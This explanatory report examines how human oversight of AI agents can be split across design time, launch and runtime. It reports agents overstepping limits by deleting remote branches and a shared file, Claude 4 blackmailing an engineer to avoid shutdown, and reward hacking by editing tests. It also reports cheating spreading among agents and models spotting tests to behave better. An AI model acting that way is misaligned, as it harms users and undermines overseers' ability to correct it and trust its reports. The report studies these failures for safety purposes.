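# Allocating Oversight of AI Agents Across Design Time, Launch and Runtime

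## The three points at which people can oversee an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by using tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Oversight is what people do, directly or through tools they set up, to prevent, detect or correct an agent's errors. People can oversee an agent at three points. Design time is the period before release, when a company trains and tests the agent and chooses the product's default settings. Launch is the moment a user or an organisation gives the agent a task, instructions and permissions. Runtime is when the agent carries out the task.

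Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, remarked in a February 2026 study of agents in use that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but most descriptions have a common core. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes systems that use tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a web browser to pursue goals, often stated by a user in ordinary language, with much less human oversight or help. This makes the timing of oversight important, because an agent may act before anyone reads its output, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer before acting on it.

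### One request and three chances to catch the mistake

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked it to "clean up old branches". In git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a remote server shared by the team. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

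The case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In Anthropic's reading, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help with a task goes beyond what the user authorised. There was no attacker or hostile intent. The same log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

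At design time, the developer could have trained the model to ask a question whenever a destructive request can be read in two ways. It could also have shipped a product that pauses before any destructive step. Claude Code's older default took this second approach, asking for the user's approval before every command.

At launch, the user could have written "delete my local branches that I've already merged". Or the user's organisation could have given the agent credentials that don't allow deletion on the shared server, so that it couldn't have deleted anything there however it interpreted the request.

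At runtime, a person or an action classifier could have checked the delete command before it ran. An action classifier is a model that judges each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic has since built one, and under its instructions "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete.

These fixes require different things from people. Better wording takes almost no effort, but the user has to notice that the request is ambiguous, and people who write ambiguous sentences usually don't. Restricted credentials require someone to have thought about deletion in advance. The runtime check requires someone to be paying attention at the right moment, but it doesn't require foresight.

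### Who acts, and what they can know

The developer acts at design time. It can run the agent thousands of times, learn which mistakes it tends to make, and change the model itself, which nobody downstream can do. But it can't know where the agent will be used. It has never seen this team's server and doesn't know which branches someone still needs. In practice, "the developer" may be several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents gives separate duties to the firm that makes the model, the firm that builds the agent around it, the organisation that deploys it and the cloud platform that hosts it. It also warns that the chance to build in meaningful controls can shrink substantially once an agent is in use.

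The deploying organisation and the user both act at launch. The organisation knows its own systems. In the setup Anthropic documents, for instance, it lists the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. The organisation doesn't know what its staff will ask for next week. The user knows that, and only the user knows whether "old branches" meant the local ones. But the user can't yet see the steps, because the agent hasn't chosen them.

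At runtime, the person overseeing the agent is usually the user again or a colleague assigned to watch it, though software often does most of the monitoring. This person can see the actual command, including the branch names. They may not know why the agent chose it or what the agent will do next, and they may have only seconds to decide.

So more oversight at one stage doesn't automatically make up for less at another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. In the branch case, a plan that read "find old branches, then delete them" would have looked fine to almost anyone, because the mistake was in which branches the command named. Conversely, a person who approves commands one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and miss that together they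 are harmful.

### Where the division comes from

The three stages come from a debate about autonomous weapon systems, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), submitted for a meeting of experts on these weapons in Geneva that April, distinguishes the development of the weapon, including its programming, the decision of a commander or operator to activate it, and its operation, when it selects and attacks targets. People clearly exercise control at the first two stages. The ICRC asks whether that control is "sufficient to overcome minimal or no human control at this last stage".

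The ICRC answered that this depends on how predictable the weapon is. If a missile-defence system stays in one place, does one job against one kind of target and runs for a limited time, its behaviour may be predictable enough for the operator who switches it on to answer for the results. A weapon that moves over a wide area for a long time, with several tasks and several kinds of target, may well be too unpredictable for that. The ICRC also noted that programmers might not know the situations in which someone later uses their weapon, and developers of coding agents have the same problem.

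Four years later, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) took a firmer line in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They concluded that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control measures at the point of use, so good design does not relieve the user of judging the particular case. They don't require somebody to watch every operation, because they also count as control the limits that a user places on area, duration and type of target for a specific attack. They allow that a weapon aimed only at objects might need no human supervisor in some narrow circumstances, provided those limits, and control over the surroundings, make the user certain enough that no protected people or objects are at risk.

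A coding agent with broad permissions looks more like the roaming weapon than the fixed one, since it takes on many tasks in surroundings its developers never saw. But its mistakes are usually far less grave, and people can often reverse them. The law of war requires a human judgement about each attack, while no body of law requires one about each shell command. So the ICRC's question is the right one to ask about agents, but the answer can't come from the weapons debate.

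### Sheridan's five functions

An older line of work divides up the human's job by function. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied supervisory control, meaning what is left for a person to do once a computer runs a process directly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a cycle of five steps:

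- Planning: deciding what the computer should do automatically and when to shut it down.
- Instructing, or teaching: programming that plan into the computer.
- Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
- Intervening: breaking in to stop one task and start another, or to take over in an emergency.
- Learning: using the experience to plan better.

The list of functions is not fixed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published a version with six, in which diagnosing problems is a separate step before intervention.

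For the user of a coding agent, planning and teaching happen at launch, monitoring and intervening happen at runtime, and learning starts when the run ends and is applied at the next launch. The developer goes through the same five steps on a much longer cycle. It decides what the agent should do, trains it accordingly, watches how it behaves in tests and in use, withdraws or patches it if something goes wrong, and uses what it has learned in the next version. Teaching therefore belongs to design time as well as to launch. In the branch case, the developer's lesson would have been "ask before an irreversible deletion" and the user's would have been "local branches only", and neither could easily have taught the other's lesson.

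*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies Sheridan's functions to AI agents. The more of a process people automate, the less of it they can monitor without losing the benefit of automating it. People are also bad at monitoring for long periods, because their attention drifts. The paper therefore concludes that people can oversee agents more usefully by planning and teaching before a run, when the user can set an agenda of rules for it, and by learning afterwards. This is plausible, but the argument is philosophical, and researchers could measure how well people monitor agents.

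Baum and colleagues also draw the boundaries differently. They use "runtime" for the whole time a system is in use, including when someone writes the task, when the agent acts and when someone inspects the result. This puts a person who has not yet seen any action in the same stage as a person looking at a delete command on the screen. That difference seems too important to ignore when deciding where to spend effort.

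### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose stricter definitions. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures taken after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. "Supervision" covers both. Under these definitions, a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the agent carries it out, is control, and an audit of last month's logs is oversight.

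The distinction matters because laws such as the EU AI Act require "human oversight" without making clear which kind they mean. A company can technically comply by adding a person who ticks a box but has no real power to change anything.

The boundary between control and oversight can shift, though. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults, as oversight, even though it comes early. They also describe a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector is part of the system's control if one treats the line and the inspector as a single system, but provides oversight if one treats the inspector as standing outside the line. They say management decides which description applies. A programmer who reads an agent's code before adding it to a product can likewise be described either way.

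Here "oversight" covers both halves, because deciding how to divide effort among the stages is easier if the word means the same thing at each one. Many other researchers also use it broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This includes correcting single outputs in real time, retraining or redesigning a system over a longer period, and enforcing regulations and contracts.

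The broad usage can lead people to mistake a check that only reveals an error for one that would have stopped it. For example, Anthropic's log records the deletion of remote branches but did not prevent it.

### Decisions that fall between the stages

A few common decisions are hard to assign to one stage, but most can be classified by what the person deciding can see. Someone who approves or rejects a specific action is overseeing at runtime. Someone who authorises actions the agent has not yet proposed is making a launch decision, even if the agent has already been working for an hour. A developer who makes a choice for all its customers at once is making a design-time decision.

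**A product default** is a design-time decision, even if users can change it. In August 2026, Anthropic switched the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from permission prompts to the action classifier (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who had already chosen a different setting kept it, and administrators can turn the new mode off. Overriding the default in these ways is part of launch.

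**A system prompt**, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, is classified by who wrote it. Text that the developer ships with the product counts as design time, and text that the deploying organisation adds counts as launch. One prompt can contain both, as in Anthropic's classifier, whose prompt is a fixed template with three slots where customers can say what to trust, block and exempt.

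**An allow-rule granted mid-run** is a standing permission that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. A user who clicks "don't ask again" makes two decisions. Approving the command on the screen is runtime oversight, while allowing all similar commands in future is a launch decision made mid-run. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned the prompts off altogether.

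**A plan approved mid-run** is the hardest to place. It makes more sense to treat the approval as a new launch for the remaining steps, because the person still can't see the individual actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) instead counts plan previews as runtime oversight, along with confirming single steps and interrupting the run. This has some basis, since a person who approves a revised plan halfway through has watched the run so far and knows more than they did at the start. Users seem to handle plans differently from permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and only 3% of its permission prompts, though part of that gap may be because most single commands are harmless.

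**Review after the run** is a separate stage in some schemes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists inspection time alongside design time and run-time. Here, review counts as the last part of runtime while the reviewer can still correct the result, as when a programmer reads the agent's code before merging it. A reviewer who reads old logs to tighten permissions or retrain the model is preparing for the next launch or version.

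The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. It can mean a company's release of an agent to the public or a user's decision to set that agent to work, so "safe to deploy" could mean that an agent is fit to offer to millions of customers or fit to run on one team's server. Anthropic's February 2026 study uses the word both ways, referring to how people "deploy and use agents" and to "post-deployment monitoring", which begins once the company has released the product. This section calls the company's step "release" and the user's step "launch".

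## Before release: training, testing and product defaults

Before release, a developer oversees an agent in five steps. The developer writes down how the agent should behave, trains a model to behave that way, tests the model on simulated tasks, decides whether to release it, and chooses the default settings for customers. The developer may repeat the first three steps many times, because a bad test result is a reason to train the model again.

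### From a written statement to a trained model

Anthropic's constitution is a document about how Claude should act and why. Such documents are more generally called model specs. A coding agent's spec might include a rule that the agent should ask before deleting anything it can't restore. Writing the rule down isn't enough to make the model follow it, so the developer has to train the behaviour in.

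Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It picks up general knowledge and many ideas about how AIs behave, many of them from science fiction. The developer then fine-tunes the model on transcripts in which an assistant behaves well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The ratings can come from people, from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

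Training examples can be ambiguous. If every transcript about deletion shows an agent asking before it deletes a git branch, the model might learn to ask before any irreversible step, or only before deleting branches. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that a written spec can influence which lesson a model learns. After pretraining and before fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a model spec. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed.

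### The gap in Claude 4's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic found a fault in its models and tried to remove it through training. The company had put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some of them, including Claude 4, did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In tests of this kind, called honeypots, the tester gives the agent a strong goal and some tools, and makes an unethical shortcut available.

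Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from training that accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. In a scenario with tools and a dramatic plot, the model seems to have acted like the AIs in stories it had seen in pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

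The team first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas very like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent did not take the bait. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. This worked much better. The agent acted as well in the new transcripts as in the old ones, but it now also explained its actions.

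In their best dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model only has to reply, which is very different from the test. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions on three honeypots involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
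| Test-like dilemmas, agent declines the bait | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, agent declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the answers, then revised each one to fit the constitution more closely. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

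The advice data also produced the best overall result on an automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas, by contrast, lowered the honeypot scores without reducing misalignment on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the developer loses a working test while most of the misalignment remains. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

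Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also brought a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

All this is one company's work on its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee the same result in situations the tests don't cover.

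### How far a fix carries

Seven months later, a different Anthropic team, which studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues took one failure, tried many datasets and found some that worked broadly. This shows that a broad improvement is possible, but not that it is typical. Their first attempt had the same weakness that Lindsey describes. Lindsey's remark comes from a statement of research priorities, and it's hard to know how many failed efforts the word "often" is based on.

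Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer some grounds for optimism in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The agents proposed training methods, tried them on a model and refined them using public benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with many turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for the same task.

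Methods for measuring these failures already existed, but overeager actions are harder to measure. Whether deleting a remote branch is overeager depends on what the user meant, so a benchmark needs scenarios in which the limits of the user's permission are clear to the scorer and the agent can at least discover them. If the scenarios are too clear, the benchmark misses cases like "clean up old branches", where the vague instruction caused the problem.

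Developers therefore can't assume that a fix works in situations unlike the training data. They have to test it in such situations and keep those situations out of later training.

### How a test of an agent works

Testers build a simulated workplace for the agent, which might include files, a mailbox and a command line. They set a task, let the agent run and score what it did. The agent's own report is a poor basis for the score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted finished work every time but, according to an external check, solved the problem in only 44% of its runs.

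Agents can also satisfy the check without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that they pass. People and AI judges who read through the runs can both overlook this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks. A program can detect when an agent takes one, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. Researchers can use the same setup to test whether a prompt that warns against some cheats also deters others. However, the detector is reliable only for the planted cheats.

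The widest public comparison of cheating among current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

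The definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, so it includes some overeager actions. In one run, very similar to the branch case, the agent's task was to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that saves programmers from rebuilding the same software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

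Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. But rates also differ widely within a single company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a customer can't reliably predict a model's rate from its developer alone.

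The 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so it is not the chance that the model will cheat on a given piece of office work. Small differences among the best models, such as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, probably mean little. The gap of nearly eighty times between the best and worst models is much harder to dismiss.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data, which protects against the problem Kutasov and colleagues ran into. It tests models when they come out, so its results can more easily guide a customer's choice of model or the developer's next version than the original decision to release.

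### What testers can't list in advance

Testers of ordinary software can often write down an input and the correct output, but this is much harder for an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents are appealing because they can handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. They add that thorough tests of many-step behaviour cost far more than tests of single replies, and are too expensive for most organisations that use agents.

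Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, explain why agents are hard to test. The same request can have several acceptable answers, so a test has to allow variation and still catch mistakes. The agent may also behave differently each time, so when a test fails once and then passes, the tester can't easily tell whether the cause was the agent, the environment or chance. Many failures show up in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, but not in its final output, so someone has to inspect that record or write a program to do it.

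Longer tasks make this worse. Huo and colleagues note that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to fix reported problems in a software project, and that an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a wrong turn at each step, and that the steps are independent. Tests of single steps would show an agent that is right 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one wrong turn in 40 steps is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

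Testers need many runs to detect rare failures. If they watch *n* independent runs and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a product that handles a million tasks a day. This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is the assumption the developer is least able to check.

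There is also no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Programmers can measure how much of a conventional program's code their tests run, but Huo and colleagues found no agreed equivalent for an agent's choices of tools or sequences of steps. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered areas such as security, performance, privacy or recovery from faults.

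Testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had got through, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

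The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A developer that finds a low rate of cheating when testing a model alone has therefore learned little about how a team of copies will behave.

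User reports give some idea of which problems remain after pre-release testing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 incidents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and a report can have both labels. Most incidents did little or no lasting damage, but the classifier rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than one that worked correctly. The collection can't give a failure rate because it doesn't include the number of uneventful runs, but it does suggest that overeagerness is a common complaint about released agents.

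### When a model recognises the test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves better because it has noticed that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

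Concepts correspond to patterns in a model's internal activity, and researchers can sometimes find the pattern for a particular concept and subtract it while the model runs. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted the pattern for "this is a test" from the model's activity, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

That 8% is an inexact measure of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in real use. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the true figure could be higher. Changing a model's internal activity might also affect its behaviour in other ways, which could raise or lower the figure. But the original 0% was clearly too low.

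Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two models that Anthropic trained on imitation honeypots. Thousands of examples of staged temptation could plausibly help a model recognise the next one, in which case the training damaged the test in two ways. This is an inference from the two accounts, and a more capable model might well have learned to spot tests anyway.

Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but that may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out silently that it is in a test, its written reasoning will show no sign of it. This is one reason Lindsey's team now gives more attention to monitoring a model's internal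 activity directly.

More realistic tests would help, since a model sees fewer signs that it is being tested if the files, names and tools look like those of a real company. Realism carries its own risks if agents can reach real systems from the test environment. In 2026, British government testers found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, 2026).

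### Releasing a model in stages

Because testing leaves these gaps, a developer can widen access to a model gradually. OpenAI described such a system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before OpenAI releases it to customers.

Staff can test an agent by using it in their own work, without scripted scenarios. Employees bring real tasks and files, and they are easier to question afterwards than customers. In October 2026, Anthropic published examples of unintended actions that it had seen in evaluations and in internal use of Claude. However, employees of an AI company are not typical users. They probably write better instructions than most people, and they work on a narrower range of tasks.

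OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is more useful than a list of test scores because somebody has to state why the scores support the conclusion. For example, a case based on a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour would have to include a reason to believe that the model hadn't recognised the tests. But a safety case can't be better than its evidence, and for an agent much of that evidence comes from the kinds of test that leave these gaps.

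OpenAI also built controls for the research stage after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. It now trains those models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

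Thirty-five seconds is quick for a large computing operation, but an agent can delete a set of branches in about a second. The thirty-five seconds also begin only after somebody has noticed a problem and given the order. The halt system is therefore useful against problems that continue or spread, such as an agent working its way through a network, but it would not help the user who lost the branches.

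### One fix reaches every run, and so does one mistake

Product defaults are the developer's last decision and probably the easiest to underrate. For example, Anthropic changed how most new Claude Code sessions are overseen by switching to automatic checking, without any retraining.

Design choices also determine what people can oversee later. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while products give them almost no means of doing it. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses, as well as displays that help people track what an agent is doing. For example, if a product doesn't keep a readable record of each step in an agent's trajectory, even a careful reviewer can't find the failures that appear only in those steps.

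Fixes made at this stage reach every user. Training the model to ask about ambiguous deletions solves the problem even for people who would never have thought of it, while a user who learns to write "local branches only" solves it only for themselves. The work may be expensive, but the developer pays for it once and can spread the cost over millions of runs. Anthropic has used the methods from Kutasov and colleagues in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

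Mistakes in training also reach every user. Users who write careless instructions make different mistakes, and most come to no harm, but a gap in training affects all users, including careful ones. The Claude 4 models' safety training contained almost no tool use, so every agent built on them started with that weakness. A fix that only hides a problem from the tests is worse, because the developer then releases the model with more confidence.

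The reach of developers' decisions is also a reason for them to be cautious about what they settle in advance. An agent that asks before every deletion would have saved the team's remote branches. But it would also frustrate someone whose agent clears out temporary files all day, and that person would soon turn the questions off. The developer can train the agent to tell the two situations apart only if the agent has information that distinguishes them, and often it has none until the user says which files matter.

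## At launch: the task, the plan and the permissions

Anyone who launches an agent makes at least five decisions, usually without noticing most of them. The user in the branch case made all five by typing four words. The first three are whether to use an agent, how to word the task and whether to ask to see a plan. The fourth is which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, though the user may simply accept what the product and their organisation have already chosen. The fifth is when, if ever, the agent must come back and ask.

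### Whether to use an agent at all

Some tasks don't need an agent. A programmer can use a short script to delete every local branch they've already merged, and the script will work the same way next week. An agent is more useful when the task calls for judgement that is hard to script, such as working out which branches their owners have abandoned.

Price rarely stops a user from trying an agent on a task. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra questioned a simulated client and then produced software that passed every test on 67 of the tasks, at an average cost of about $5.40 each. The benchmark leaves out parts of the real jobs, such as connecting to the client's accounts, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable. Still, a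 user could lose far more by relying on one of the 33 failures than by paying for the attempt. Before launching the agent, they should know how they would recognise a failure and what the agent could break before they noticed.

Anthropic has made automatic checking of Claude's actions the default, but it still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Baum and colleagues set a stricter condition for high-risk uses: the user must be able to state limits in a form the agent can follow, check what it did against those limits, and revise them afterwards. If current technology can't support this, they argue, people should put off using the agent until it can. Not using an agent is also a form of oversight, and it is the only decision at launch that rules out every mistake the agent could make.

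### What a question is worth

Most requests leave something out. Researchers have measured how much this hurts agents' performance by removing details from well-described tasks and comparing agents that can ask about the missing details with agents that can't.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a vaguer version of each of 500 software problem reports. Agents worked from the full report, from the vague one, or from the vague one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions let agents solve up to 74% more problems than they did from the vague report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

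In those runs, the instructions required the agents to ask. In a second experiment, each agent saw either a full or a vague report and decided whether to ask. When the prompt said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague reports, and Qwen 3 Coder asked about none of them. When the prompt called questions critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about only 18% and rarely asked unnecessarily. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the full reports. Inviting questions in the prompt therefore helps with some models but mostly creates interruptions with others.

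Those models are now old, but Li and colleagues found a large benefit with much newer ones. In their set-up, the agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files. It can question a simulated client without limit, and another model checks the client's answers for accuracy. The agent must then build the software without further help. Li and colleagues also tried three other arrangements with two of the cheaper models. The table gives the share of tasks on which the software passed every test.

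| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request and files | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions at any time, including while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The jump from 6% to 49% probably overstates how much asking questions helps in ordinary use. The tests run the finished software in a particular way, which the agent may have to ask the client about. An agent that couldn't ask might therefore fail even if it had built something the client would have liked. The simulated client was also always available and knew every requirement, whereas real clients often discover what they want when they see the first version.

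The gap between 49% and 75% is better evidence of the agents' own judgement, because they chose when to stop asking. Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, agents typically began coding after learning between a third and just over half of the hidden requirements in full.

When a task description leaves something out, an agent that doesn't ask about it makes an assumption, which someone then has to find. Asking at the start is much easier. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find such assumptions. They deleted conditions from documents describing programming projects. One was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking. Eight models then had to identify the corresponding choices in the finished code. The best scored about 0.56 out of 1, even with a tool that organised the evidence.

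### Ask early, but look first

In the SWE-Clar results, agents that could ask questions throughout the work did worse than agents that had to finish asking before they started, even though the first group had more chances to learn. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns a requirement halfway through may confuse it with assumptions it has already built into the code. Their evidence is indirect. The agents that asked throughout were also worse at answering questions about what the client wanted.

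In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing more finely. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needed. The agent couldn't ask for the information, so the results measure its value at each point independently of the agent's skill at asking.

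The clearest results come from short tasks in which the agents had to use various online tools. When the missing information was the goal, agents that got no clarification succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% if the clarification came 10% of the way through, but only to 50% if it came 30% of the way through. Delaying clarification from 10% to 30% therefore removed about three quarters of the benefit, and by 70% clarification no longer helped.

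Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input, such as which data source to use, can wait until about halfway. Their figures support this only weakly. Success was 46% when the answer came at the 10% mark, 36% when it came at the halfway point, and 33% with no answer. Supplying a missing constraint stayed useful for longer in a set of code repairs, where a rule given at the 90% mark still led to 68% success, compared with 56% without it. Some of these groups contained only a handful of tasks, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The steep early drop for goals is the most convincing result.

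Agents left to themselves didn't ask that early. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its runs, but its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its runs, typically about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent may have to explore a task before it knows what is missing, which limits how early it can ask a useful question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks, and designed them to emerge during the work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database looks complete until the agent finds that nothing defines "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the task description.

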